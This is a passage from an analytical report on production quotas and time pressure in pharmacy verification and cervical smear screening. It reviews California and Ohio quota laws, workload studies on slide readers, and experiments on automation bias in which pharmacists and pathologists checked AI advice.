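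The trade group has a point about causes, because the surveys don't measure errors and studies of workload, such as the one in Houston, can't rule out other differences between busy and quiet shifts. But there is more evidence than its reply suggests. Gianutsos cites several studies in which errors rose significantly once pharmacists filled more than 20 to 24 prescriptions an hour. Wesley Hickman, a CVS pharmacist, resigned the day after a 13-hour shift in which he said he filled 552 prescriptions, about 42 an hour.

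The chains are also in the best position to settle the question, because they know how many prescriptions each store fills, how many people are on duty and which errors staff or patients have reported. When the New York Times asked for data on errors, the chains declined to release it. Their doubts about the evidence deserve less weight because they are withholding better evidence.

### California's ban on individual quotas

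California's ban took effect in January 2022 and applies to chains with at least 75 stores in the state. The law's definition of a quota covers prescriptions filled, services rendered, programs offered to patients and revenue obtained, but only where the chain measures an individual's work. It excludes a whole store's revenue unless the chain calculates it from the work of individuals. The United Food and Commercial Workers, a union that helped bring about the law, explained the distinction to its members in *SB 362 What is a Quota* (2023). The union had heard that many employers were "trying to skirt the law" with benchmarks that might or might not be quotas.

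The chains said the law was unclear. In a letter to the state's pharmacy board, the California Retailers Association and NACDS (2022) asked whether a goal is a quota if missing it has no consequences, and whether a goal for a whole store is a quota. They warned that a ban on performance goals could lead to smaller raises or the end of bonuses. The law's definition of a quota does not mention consequences, so a goal without them fairly clearly can still be a quota. It is harder to say whether a store-wide goal counts. Such a goal does not formally measure any individual, but where only one pharmacist is on duty, it has nearly the same effect as a personal quota.

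Labor standards like those alleged at CVS may fall entirely outside the definition of a quota. Head office would use them to allot hours to a store, not to measure an individual pharmacist's work, so a chain could obey the ban and still leave pharmacists 90 seconds for each prescription. A timed queue is a borderline case. If the computer scores each pharmacist on tasks finished on time, the score looks like a formula for measuring individual work, but a score for the whole store may not.

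Chains also have a defence when a manager breaks the rule. Under the California Legislature's *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 4317* (2021), the board may act against a chain unless the chain demonstrates by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that the violation was contrary to its policy. But a written policy can miss informal targets. Corporate pharmacies in British Columbia had assured the College that business targets did not exist, while half of the respondents who worked in such pharmacies reported pressure to meet them.

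It is unclear how often California enforces the ban. The chains' 2022 letter mentions "enforcement activity". The California State Board of Pharmacy's *Citation Presentation* (2026) covers the fiscal year up to May 2026 and lists 30 violations under the board's powers to impose higher fines on chains. None was a quota violation, but the board may have used its separate power to enforce the quota ban. Twelve concerned the duty to consult with patients. The Legislature stated that such consultations can find and correct prescription errors 89% of the time, and that timed metrics discourage consultation.

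### Staffing rules in Ohio and other states

Ohio's 2024 rules deal more directly with staffing. According to Gianutsos, pharmacies must schedule enough people to minimise fatigue and distraction, and may not base staffing on prescription volume alone. A pharmacist can formally request more staff, and the owner must reply in writing within 14 business days and may not retaliate. Ohio defines a quota in almost the same words as California but bans quotas only for "ancillary services", a term that usually refers to vaccinations and other work outside dispensing. On that reading, a chain may still set a target for prescriptions verified. The state also set its own deadline of three business days for a new prescription, with exceptions that include doubts about safety.

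According to the Justice Department, CVS paid $1.25 million in 2024 to resolve the Ohio board's claims that 22 stores were critically understaffed. The board put eight of the stores on probation, and CVS agreed to pay another $250,000 for closer monitoring of them.

Virginia banned production quotas through temporary emergency regulations, while similar bills failed in West Virginia, New York and Illinois. Oklahoma bars employers from disciplining pharmacists who report inadequate staffing. Vermont can sanction a chain's stores when corporate policy is behind unprofessional conduct, and it brought a case against Walgreens, according to papers of the California State Board of Pharmacy (2022). A staffing law that California added in 2023 generally requires chain pharmacies to have a clerk or technician dedicated to pharmacy work during normal business hours, and it lets a pharmacist close the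 pharmacy if staffing is unsafe (Hinshaw, *California Expands "No Pharmacist Left Alone" Pharmacy Staffing Requirements*, 2023). Neither California nor Ohio limits how many prescriptions one person may check, although American laboratories have a daily cap on cervical smears.

### Walgreens' change and the position in 2026

Walgreens announced on October 26, 2022 that it would immediately stop using task-based metrics in performance reviews of pharmacy staff. A spokesperson told Anderson that pharmacists would "continue to have visibility into" clinical and patient outcome metrics, but that their annual reviews would not measure them against any metrics. The company declined to say how the change would affect their daily work. Walgreens was short of pharmacists at the time and had reduced hours at thousands of stores, so it had a reason to make the job more attractive whether or not it thought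 the metrics caused errors.

After this change, a low score no longer counted against a pharmacist in the annual review, which may matter to one deciding whether to phone a doctor. But the pharmacist would have no more time for the call if the store's hours still depended on how many prescriptions head office expected.

Walgreens settled the government's claims in April 2025, so no trial tested the allegation that its metrics had left pharmacists too little time to check controlled substances. The agreement (Justice Department, 2025) covers alleged violations up to March 2023, about four months after the change in reviews.

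California's quota ban remains in force, and the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1503* (2025) did not change it, though it amended dozens of other pharmacy provisions. But Bounthavong writes that neither the ban nor Walgreens' decision has eliminated productivity metrics, and that unsafe conditions and medication errors have continued.

### Whether errors fell

There is no good evidence that errors fell after any of these changes. Bounthavong concluded in March 2026 that the effects of the new laws had "yet to be determined". California's mandatory error reports can't show whether errors fell after the quota ban, because they began in September 2025, more than three and a half years after it took effect. By then the state had also changed its staffing rules, so even if the reports went back to before the ban, it would be hard to separate the effect of fewer quotas from that of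 more staff.

California's quota ban applies only to chains with 75 or more stores in the state, so researchers could still use the reports for a narrower comparison between chains at or just above that threshold and chains just below it. They would need to allow for differences in prescription volume, staffing and willingness to report. They still could not calculate a miss rate unless the chains also disclosed how many errors their pharmacists caught.

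## Cervical smear readers given production targets

In cervical smear laboratories, professionals review what a machine has selected for them. In two small studies, researchers raised the number of slides they expected each professional to finish. These studies are the closest direct test found of how a target affects human checking. The researchers set the targets without AI, and nobody faced discipline for missing one.

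### Reading 22 fields of a slide

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells from the cervix that a laboratory puts on a glass slide and stains. A cytotechnologist, called a reader here, examines the slide under a microscope for cells that are cancerous or might become cancerous. Slides that look abnormal go on to a pathologist. The reader can report a slide as normal without anyone else reviewing it. About 10% of these slides are rechecked, but nobody is likely to notice abnormal cells the reader missed on the rest.

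Abnormal findings come in grades. "Atypical" cells are an uncertain result, a low-grade lesion is a mild change, and a high-grade lesion is the most likely to turn into cancer.

The ThinPrep Imaging System, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2003, scans each slide by computer and picks 22 small areas, or fields of view, mainly by the size and darkness of the cell nuclei. A motorised microscope then takes the reader to each field. If all 22 look normal, the reader may sign out the slide without looking at the rest. If any field contains an abnormality, the reader must review the whole slide, which has about 120 fields according to the manufacturer's label, Hologic's *Operation Summary and Clinical Information*.

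An abnormal smear can be missed because the computer leaves out the abnormal cells or because the reader dismisses cells that the computer selected. The computer seems to do its part well. In a Hologic test of 33 samples with cancer or a closely related abnormality, the 22 fields included abnormal cells every time. The full-review rule makes the reader's part harder under time pressure, because calling one doubtful cell abnormal means looking at roughly a hundred more fields. The quickest way for the reader to save time is to decide that nothing is wrong, as it is for a pharmacist who would otherwise have to phone a prescriber.

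### A target 15% above the fastest safe pace

*Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) examined how fast readers could work with this system without losing accuracy. The study took place at PA Labs in Indianapolis, which employed ten readers and processed about 90,000 smears a year. Three readers, with 2.5, 7.5 and 18.5 years of experience, screened 9,667 slides over eight weeks, and the laboratory's other readers rescreened every one.

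For the first three weeks, the readers worked at their usual speed. For the next three, the researchers encouraged them to work as fast as they felt was safe. In the final two weeks, each reader was expected to be about 15% more productive than their own average in the second phase. The researchers stressed that this was not a quota and that there was no minimum. The readers didn't know about the phases in advance, and nobody suggested how they might speed up. The laboratory also relieved them of their clerical checks, which normally took about a minute per slide.

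| | Phase 1: usual speed | Phase 3: expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per reader per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides given a full review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| False-negative fraction | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The readers largely met the expectation. Their average hourly rate rose by 14% between the second and third phases, and they ran out of slides before the end of their shifts. Daily screening time fell from 7.3 hours to 6.7, so longer screening days can't explain the results.

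Rescreening found 11 false negatives (abnormal cases that the first reader called normal) in phase 1 and 21 in phase 3, or 3.9 and 6.8 per 1,000 slides. The difference could be due to chance (P = .08). If it is real, a laboratory of this size would miss about 250 more cases a year, though many would be uncertain findings.

The true numbers are probably higher, because rescreeners also miss cases. Elsheikh and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that rescreening finds only 30% of missed cases. Tripling the counts gives 33 misses at the usual speed and 63 under the expectation, or miss rates of roughly 10% and 17%. They report that the difference then becomes highly significant (P < .01), but tripling the counts adds no observations, so P = .08 is still the better guide to how uncertain the result is.

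### How the readers kept up

The researchers interviewed the three readers four days after the study ended. Despite the assurances, the readers had set themselves a quota and kept to it, and two of them used a timer to maintain their pace. They stopped looking beyond the edges of the 22 fields, although the laboratory normally encouraged this. They also raised their threshold for calling a cell abnormal and ignored subtle signs that would usually have led them to review the whole slide.

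A record of slides per day wouldn't show some of the other changes. The readers stopped showing difficult cases to colleagues because it took too long. They sometimes couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They felt that their main job was to get through slides, thought less about patients, and felt guilty about it. All three were comfortable with the pace of phase 1 but said they couldn't routinely work at the later speeds.

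These accounts fit the measurements, since the readers spent less time per slide and did fewer full reviews. They also fit a trial that Elsheikh and colleagues cite, in which most of the cases that readers missed had abnormal cells in at least one of the 22 fields they were shown.

The three readers faced no penalty for missing the expected number of slides, but they behaved as if it were compulsory. The interviews suggest that the formal difference between an expectation and a quota matters less than it seems. However, the readers knew that researchers were counting their slides, so they may have taken the number more seriously than staff who have worked under a target for years.

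### How well the numbers hold up

The study had no control group, and every reader went through the phases in the same order. A smaller share of the smears that arrived in the last two weeks may have been abnormal, or the readers may have tired of the study. Having a few colleagues read at their usual speed throughout would have helped to rule out these explanations. The readers also knew that someone would rescreen all their work, which may have made them less careful, especially at high speed.

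Another weakness could have hidden some of the effect. When the three readers sped up, the rescreeners had about a third more slides to check on a full day. If the rescreeners hurried too, they would have found a smaller share of the misses in phase 3.

The article also gives two different totals for abnormal slides in phase 3. The figures for individual readers add up to 267 of 3,107 slides, or 8.6%, but the combined figure is 300, or 9.7%. Neither matches the published 8.3%. The published percentages for all abnormal slides and for atypical cells would both be about right if the readers had screened about 3,600 slides, around 500 more than they did.

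Whether the drop in abnormal findings from 10.4% could easily be chance depends on which total is correct. With 267, the drop is unlikely to be chance (P ≈ .02), and the false-negative fraction becomes 7.9%, which also differs significantly from phase 1 (P ≈ .04). With 300, the drop could easily be chance (P ≈ .33). The article's P < .001 doesn't follow from either total. The larger total may be correct, because the separate counts for atypical cells and for low-grade and high-grade lesions already add up to 268.

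In a later presentation, Elsheikh argued that the readers had missed real abnormalities, citing tests for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer. Among women whose smears the readers called atypical, the share with high-risk HPV rose from 47.6% to 58.6%, which suggests that the readers had begun to flag only the clearer cases. But the counts also allow a more reassuring interpretation, because the readers flagged atypical smears with HPV at nearly the same rate in phase 1 (89, or 3.2% of all slides) and phase 3 (102, or 3.3%). If those counts are right, nearly all of the fall in atypical findings was among women without the virus, who are at much lower risk.

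It is also unclear how much the target itself contributed. The individual readers' figures show the share of slides they called abnormal in each phase:

| | Usual speed | As fast as felt safe | Expectation 15% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 10.4% | 12.1% | 9.8% |
| Reader 2 | 9.0% | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| Reader 3 | 11.7% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| All three | 10.4% | 9.2% | 8.6% |

Reader 3, the fastest, had the largest fall in accuracy, all of it before a target was set, when the researchers had asked readers to go only as fast as felt safe. For the three readers together, the further drop after the target was set is small enough that it could be due to chance. The study is therefore better evidence about pace than about targets. It also suggests that asking professionals to go only as fast as feels safe may not protect their accuracy.

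### A second laboratory and other workloads

Levi and colleagues repeated the design over six weeks with three readers and a competing system, FocalPoint GS, which selects ten fields per slide. Elsheikh, one of the researchers, reports that the readers went from 76.7 to 114.1 slides a day and from 5.5 to 3.7 minutes per slide. Full reviews fell from 38% to 19%, and abnormal findings from 15.5% to 10.5%.

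The false-negative fraction also rose, but by an uncertain amount. The presentation reports 1% in the first phase and 6.9% in the last, but describes this as a 60% increase. That rise would be almost sevenfold, and a 60% increase ending at 6.9% would have started at about 4.3%. The second study makes it less likely that the Indianapolis results were specific to one laboratory or machine. But it used the same design, so a steady change in readers or smears over the weeks could have affected both studies.

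Comparisons across laboratories give similar thresholds. Elsheikh (2015) describes a review of studies that compared the ThinPrep system with reading by hand. The system consistently helped readers find more high-grade lesions when they read between 60 and 103 slides a day, but the benefit disappeared above 103. Apparently, a laboratory could not use the machine to both find more disease and get through many more slides.

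The number of slides is only a rough measure of work, because abnormal slides take longer. In *Predicting screening sensitivity from workload in gynecologic cytology*, Renshaw and Elsheikh (2011) therefore multiply slides per day by the share that are abnormal. With the ThinPrep system, accuracy seems to start falling when the result reaches about 7, or 70 slides a day if 10% are abnormal. The Indianapolis readers were already at about 9 in phase 1, so their "usual speed" may have been too fast to be a good baseline.

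If a laboratory calculates this measure from its readers' own findings, a reader who misses more abnormalities appears to have a lighter workload. In phase 3, the published abnormal rate of 8.3% gives a figure of 9.8, but the true figure was 12.3 if abnormal slides were really as common as in phase 1.

### How the United States came to cap slides

American law limits how many slides a reader may screen, which is unusual for a profession that checks a machine's work. In November 1987, the Wall Street Journal reported on women harmed by laboratories that had wrongly called their smears normal. Some of these laboratories had workloads of about 200 slides a day or more, all read by hand (Birdsong, 2012, *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices*). A pathologist interviewed in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) recalled that before 1988 some readers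 were paid by the slide or had quotas of more than 200.

Congress passed a law on laboratory standards in 1988, and the rules that followed limited each reader to 100 slides in 24 hours, read over at least eight hours, which allows an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. A reader who works only four hours may screen 50. According to Birdsong, a limit was clearly necessary, but no robust data supported the number chosen. Some states are stricter. New York's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center, sets a maximum of 80 gynecologic slides a day and allows no exceptions.

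Supervisors must also set a personal limit for each reader, based on performance, and review it every six months. An inspector told Paxton that 95% to 99% of readers have the legal maximum as their limit. If a reader goes over the limit, the laboratory has to rescreen everything that person read that day. The same inspector had never seen a laboratory discover such a breach by itself.

When the FDA approved the ThinPrep system, it allowed up to 200 slides a day. The figure came from a clinical trial with eight readers, most of whom screened for only part of the day. The fastest reader screened about 120 slides a day in an average of 4.2 hours, which Hologic scaled up to 230 slides in eight hours. The two readers who screened for nearly eight hours averaged about 110 slides a day. For FocalPoint GS, the FDA allowed 170 slides a day, although none of the readers with reported data had averaged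 more than five hours of screening a day.

Papers from CLIAC (2012), a federal advisory committee on laboratories, explain how the FDA's reviewers calculated the upper limit. The reviewers left out data from readers whose accuracy had declined, took an hourly rate near the top of the remaining range and multiplied it by eight, with no allowance for breaks. They considered the result acceptable as an upper limit but not for setting everyday productivity. It is doubtful even as an upper limit, because it assumes that people can work for eight hours at the rate they manage for four.

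The fastest laboratory in the ThinPrep trial also found the largest share of abnormal slides, 94.2%. But its two readers worked short days at a pace they could manage, so their results can't show whether speed would do harm if an employer asked slower colleagues to match them for a full shift.

Elsheikh calculated how long a reader has for each microscope field when reading 200 slides in eight hours. Each slide gets 144 seconds. Handling and aligning it takes 48 seconds and computer entries take 43, which leaves 53 seconds for the 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field. At 100 slides a day, the reader has about 9 seconds per field.

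A maximum can also turn into a target. The pathologist who spoke to Paxton worried that laboratories might treat the limit as "something to shoot for". Hologic tells laboratories never to use the limit as an expectation for daily productivity. Elsheikh wrote in 2015 that some laboratories encouraged readers to meet other targets, called "expectations", which are not usually considered illegal if they are individual and there is no daily minimum. The Indianapolis study's expectation was of this type. California's ban on pharmacy quotas, by contrast, applies whether or not there is a penalty.

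### How to count half a slide

For several years, laboratories and inspectors disagreed about how to count a slide that a reader had examined both in selected fields and in full. The FDA settled this in July 2010. A slide counts as half if the reader looks only at the selected fields, as one if the reader reviews it in full by hand, and as one and a half if the reader does both. The total may not exceed 100 a day. The FDA (2016) later gave the equivalent times per slide as 2.4, 4.8 and 7.2 minutes.

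The American Society of Cytopathology, a professional society, considered this limit too high. In 2011, a task force that Elsheikh chaired recommended that a laboratory's readers should average no more than 70 slides a day by the same count. Elsheikh gives the example of a reader who screens 100 slides and reviews 20 of them in full:

80 × 0.5 + 20 × 1.5 = 40 + 30 = 70

Each slide therefore counts as 0.5 plus the share that the reader reviews in full. This has an awkward consequence, because a reader who does fewer full reviews may legally screen more slides:

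| Slides reviewed in full | Most slides a day under the federal cap of 100 | Most slides a day under the society's 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 140 |
| 3% | 188 | 132 |
| 15% | 153 | 107 |
| 20% | 142 | 100 |
| 30% | 125 | 87 |

The 3% row is realistic, since Elsheikh and colleagues cite an Irish study with that rate. The society closed part of the gap by recommending that readers fully review at least 15% of slides, or twice the share that are abnormal, whichever is greater. It also recommended no more than seven hours of screening a day, with compulsory breaks.

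By this count, the Indianapolis readers averaged about 66 slides a day in phase 1, just within the society's limit, and 83 in phase 3, well above it. Federal rules allow up to 84 slides in the 6.7 hours they spent screening, so if accuracy did fall in phase 3, it fell at a workload those rules still allow.

The minimum share of full reviews would not have revealed that readers were missing abnormalities. They reviewed 20.1% of slides in full, which is above the minimum of 16.6%, twice the published abnormal rate in phase 3. Had they still been finding abnormalities in 10.4% of slides, the minimum would have been 20.8%, and they would have fallen just short. Missing abnormalities lowers the minimum, unless the laboratory calculates it using the abnormal rate from a period when readers worked more slowly.

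Many laboratories were already close to the society's limits. In a survey of 31 laboratories described by Elsheikh, all the hospital laboratories averaged 100 slides a day or fewer, counting each slide as one, while 42% of the others averaged more. About a quarter of the non-hospital laboratories did fewer full reviews than the recommended 15%. The survey covered only about 5% of American readers, and large commercial laboratories, where pressure for output may be greatest, did not participate significantly.

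### The Genius system

Hologic's newer product, the Genius Digital Diagnostics System, uses AI in the modern sense. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes a scanner that makes a digital image of the whole slide and a neural network that picks the cells most likely to matter. The reader sees 30 of these cells on a screen, arranged by type, and can open 30 more or zoom into any part of the slide. A reader who is unsure should look at the glass slide under a microscope. American laboratories have been able to use the system since early 2024.

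A case that a reader diagnoses on screen counts as half a slide, so one person may review up to 200 cases a day, according to Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024). Going back to the glass for a full review adds one slide to the count. With the older ThinPrep system, every abnormal slide requires a full review and counts as one and a half, whereas with Genius the reader can diagnose an abnormal case on screen and count it as half. A reader who reviewed 20% of slides in full could screen at most 142 a day with ThinPrep, but could come close to 200 with Genius.

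In the clinical trial, teams of one reader and one pathologist at four laboratories examined 1,994 slides by hand, then with the ThinPrep system and then with Genius. An expert panel decided the correct diagnoses. The teams recognised 81.5% of high-grade lesions and cancers as such with Genius, 77.9% with the ThinPrep system and 74.0% by hand. They also gave more false alarms with Genius. Of the slides with any abnormality, they called 8.3% normal with Genius and 9.9% by hand. The one worrying result was that they called cancer slides normal in 4 of 96 readings with Genius and 1 of 96 by hand, but these numbers are too small to show a real difference.

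Accuracy may be lower in routine work than in the trial. Between 31% and 39% of the trial slides at each laboratory were abnormal, far more than in ordinary screening, and Birdsong warned that people may become worse at detecting abnormalities when they are rare.

Hologic also timed the 12 readers in the trial. Their median time per case ranged from 46 to 148 seconds, and a reader's speed had almost no relationship to the share of abnormal cases they found. Hologic takes this as evidence that review time did not affect performance, but the comparison is between different people, each working at their own pace. The fastest reader found 92.3% of the abnormal cases, perhaps because of greater skill, and might have found fewer at 30 seconds per case. To measure a target's effect, researchers have to change the same reader's pace, as Elsheikh and Levi did.

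Two recent studies come from ProPath, a large laboratory in Dallas, and both have co-authors from Hologic. In *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2025), two pairs of readers and pathologists examined 1,500 routine cases with both Genius and the older ThinPrep system. Readers took an average of 65 seconds per case with Genius and 133 with ThinPrep. With Genius, the pairs flagged 74 of the 87 cases the laboratory had originally diagnosed as abnormal, compared with 66 with ThinPrep, though this difference could be chance. They also flagged more of the cases the laboratory had called normal.

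These readers saved time because they had a better tool, and unlike in Indianapolis, they flagged more cases at the faster speed instead of fewer. At 65 seconds per case, a reader could get through the legal maximum of 200 cases in about 3.6 hours, before allowing for breaks, patient histories and other tasks. Few readers could reach that maximum with the older systems, but an employer could now plausibly expect it every day.

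*Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) covers 512,177 cases at the same laboratory from January 2023 to March 2025, before and after it adopted Genius in August 2024. Average cases per reader per day rose from 74.5 to 94.7, and the laboratory needed about 8 readers a day instead of 10. Four newer readers who only screened smears roughly doubled their output, with one going from 61 to 122 cases a day. Four experienced readers, who had other duties and were already fast, increased theirs by 5% to 17%.

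The share of cases with an abnormal diagnosis rose from 4.9% to 6.4%, the opposite of what happened in the two target studies. This is good evidence that higher output doesn't always mean fewer findings, but weaker evidence that readers missed fewer abnormal cases, because Weatherhead and colleagues did not compare the diagnoses with biopsies and acknowledge that some of the increase may reflect readers still learning the system. The newer readers might also have become faster without the system.

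Neither study tested a production target, and no published study appears to have raised readers' targets on Genius. ProPath may already have some of the data needed to estimate how many abnormalities its readers miss. During the study period, staff rechecked 65,060 cases for quality control by fully reviewing the glass slides. Weatherhead and colleagues do not report how often those rechecks found an abnormality the first reader missed, or whether that share changed as daily output rose.

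## Pharmacists, pathologists and radiologists: wrong AI advice and time pressure

In experiments with pharmacists, pathologists and radiologists, researchers knew which AI advice was wrong and counted how often the professionals followed it. Some of these experiments also limited the time for each decision, but none tested quotas.

### Automation bias and divided attention

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows the advice is wrong. Psychologists call it an error of omission when a pharmacist releases the wrong pills because the software didn't flag them, and an error of commission when a pharmacist sends back a correctly filled bottle because the software rejected it.

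People can also stop watching a machine closely, which psychologists call complacency. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

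After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. The problem therefore arose when the machine behaved predictably and people had other work that needed attention. A review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), likewise concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

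Pharmacists usually have such competing tasks. In focus groups run by Zheng and colleagues, pharmacists said they verify medicines while multitasking and with frequent distractions. Experiments with AI advice may underestimate how much people miss at work, because they often give participants a single task in a quiet room.

### Pharmacists checking pills with AI help

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, University of Michigan, 2025) tested 30 American pharmacists on mock verification. Each pharmacist compared a photograph of a filled bottle with a reference image of the prescribed pill, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each did this 100 times with AI help and 100 times without, in random order.

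Two groups of 15 pharmacists each received a different form of AI help. One group saw a simple display that marked whether the pill's imprint, color, shape and score line matched. The other group also saw a histogram of 50 model predictions, which showed how certain the model was.

In the block with AI help, 24 of the 100 bottles contained the wrong pills. The AI gave wrong advice on 18 bottles, approving 2 of the misfilled ones and rejecting 16 of the 76 correct ones. The model normally identifies pills with 98.46% accuracy, but the researchers deliberately chose more images that it had got wrong, which lowered its accuracy to 79%. (In three cases it misidentified the pill but still correctly advised rejection.)

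| Pharmacists' wrong decisions | Without AI | Simple display | Display with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bottles | 8.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Misfilled bottles accepted when the AI advised rejecting | 18.8% | 8.2% | 3.9% |
| Misfilled bottles accepted when the AI advised accepting | 18.8% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| Correct bottles rejected when the AI advised accepting | 5.4% | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| Correct bottles rejected when the AI advised rejecting | 5.4% | 18.8% | 13.8% |

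The figures without AI are the overall rates for misfilled and correct bottles, because the pharmacists had no advice to follow. Across all misfilled bottles, pharmacists missed 18.8% without AI, about 9.5% with the simple display and 5% with the histogram. On average, the AI clearly helped, even though it made far more errors than it normally would.

There is much less evidence on the AI's most dangerous mistake, approving the wrong pills. Each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, for a total of 30 decisions in each group. Pharmacists accepted 7 of the 30 with the simple display and 5 with the histogram. That is a difference of only two decisions, though Lester and colleagues conclude that showing the model's uncertainty protected against bad advice. At the rate they accepted wrong pills without AI, pharmacists would have accepted between five and six of the 30, so the trial doesn't show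 that the AI's wrong approvals made them miss more.

False alarms had a clearer effect. Each group made 240 decisions about correct bottles that the AI had rejected, and the pharmacists wrongly rejected about 45 with the simple display and 33 with the histogram. At the rate without AI, they would have wrongly rejected about 13. The block without AI used different pictures, which may explain some of the increase. The bottles the AI got wrong may also have been harder for people. In a later experiment with the same model, 93% of its errors involved mistaking one pill for another of the same color and shape.

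Pharmacists also needed more time when the AI wrongly rejected a bottle. With the simple display, they took an average of 9.3 seconds, compared with 6.3 seconds when the AI correctly rejected one. With the histogram, the times were 7.6 and 5.4 seconds. A target of a few seconds per bottle would therefore be hardest to meet when the pharmacist has to work out whether the AI is wrong.

Pharmacists worked faster with the histogram than without AI, except when the AI wrongly rejected a bottle, whereas the simple display never made them faster. But the histogram group was on average seven years younger than the other group, which may explain part of their speed.

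Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, used webcams to track where the same 30 pharmacists looked. AI help did not reduce how often they looked at the filled pills. When the advice was wrong, they looked at the pills for longer, a median of 1.30 seconds compared with 0.81, which suggests that they were still comparing the pills with the reference image. However, 16 of the 18 pieces of wrong advice were false alarms, so the pharmacists were mostly rechecking bottles that the AI had rejected. There is little evidence here about what they do when the AI approves the wrong pills and nothing prompts them to look again.

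The trial differed from pharmacy work in ways that probably kept the pharmacists alert. Almost a quarter of the bottles were misfilled, the AI was often wrong, and the pharmacists rated their trust in the AI after each decision they made with its help. They also had no time limit and no other customers to serve.

*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) reports the later experiment, which examined when the AI should give its opinion. Fifty pharmacists worked with two versions. One showed the AI's assessment from the start, and the other showed it only after the pharmacist had decided, and only if the AI disagreed. Correct predictions changed pharmacists' trust by an average of 3 points on a 100-point scale, and wrong ones changed it by 16. Trust fell most when the AI interrupted a pharmacist who had correctly accepted a bottle.

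Asking for the pharmacist's decision first keeps it independent of the AI, but no warning appears if both approve the wrong pills. Kim and colleagues analysed trust rather than accuracy, so it is unclear which version would let fewer errors through. Lower trust could make a pharmacist check more carefully or dismiss the next correct warning.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested faulty AI advice with and without a time limit. The 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because genetic tests require enough tumor DNA to be reliable. For direct DNA sequencing, the threshold is 25% tumor cells. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage in a sample below that threshold, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the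 wrong treatment.

Each participant assessed 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI estimate on screen. In each round, half the images had a 10-second countdown. The AI, a real model, was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The researchers counted a case as automation bias (a "harmful switch" in the table) if the expert was on the correct side of the 25% threshold when working alone, the AI was on the wrong side, and the expert moved to the wrong side when using the AI.

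| | No time limit | 10-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Harmful switches | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in harmful switches, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Harmful switches were no more frequent under the time limit, but with so few cases, the study can't rule out a moderate effect. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with a true increase from about 7% to 11%.

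The average error in these cases was larger under time pressure, so Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. They did not test this difference statistically, and it is based on 19 cases in each condition. A simple comparison of the two averages gives P ≈ .19, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

There is better evidence that experts relied more on the AI when they had less time (P = .017). The measure of reliance compares how far the expert moved with how far they still were from the AI's figure:

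reliance = distance moved ÷ (distance moved + distance remaining)

Suppose an expert first estimates 20%, the AI suggests 40%, and the expert settles on 30%. The expert has moved half the distance to the AI's suggestion, so reliance is 0.5. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, also gives reliance for the harmful switches alone. It averaged 0.58 without the time limit and 0.65 with it, but both averages come from the same few cases.

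When experts have no time to count cells, relying more on the AI may be sensible, since its estimates are fairly good. The countdown added 1.7 points to the experts' average error when they worked alone and only 0.5 when they had the AI, although that difference could be due to chance. However, time pressure leaves experts less time to notice when an estimate is bad.

The overall rate of harmful switches, about 7%, is close to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical specialties. This rate is a share of all 560 estimates made with AI, including those where the AI was right and a harmful switch was impossible, so the share of AI errors that experts accepted must be higher. But some experts might have changed their answers on a second viewing even without the AI, and a second round without AI would have shown how many.

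Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in real laboratories comes from the number of specimens waiting. A pathologist with a long queue can hurry through an easy image and spend a minute on a difficult one. A countdown on each image prevents this, so it is more like a strict time standard for each item than an ordinary heavy workload.

### Does more time reduce reliance on AI?

Results from other studies conflict on how time pressure affects reliance on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on it more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which participants with more time were more likely to abandon their initial decision and accept the AI's recommendation.

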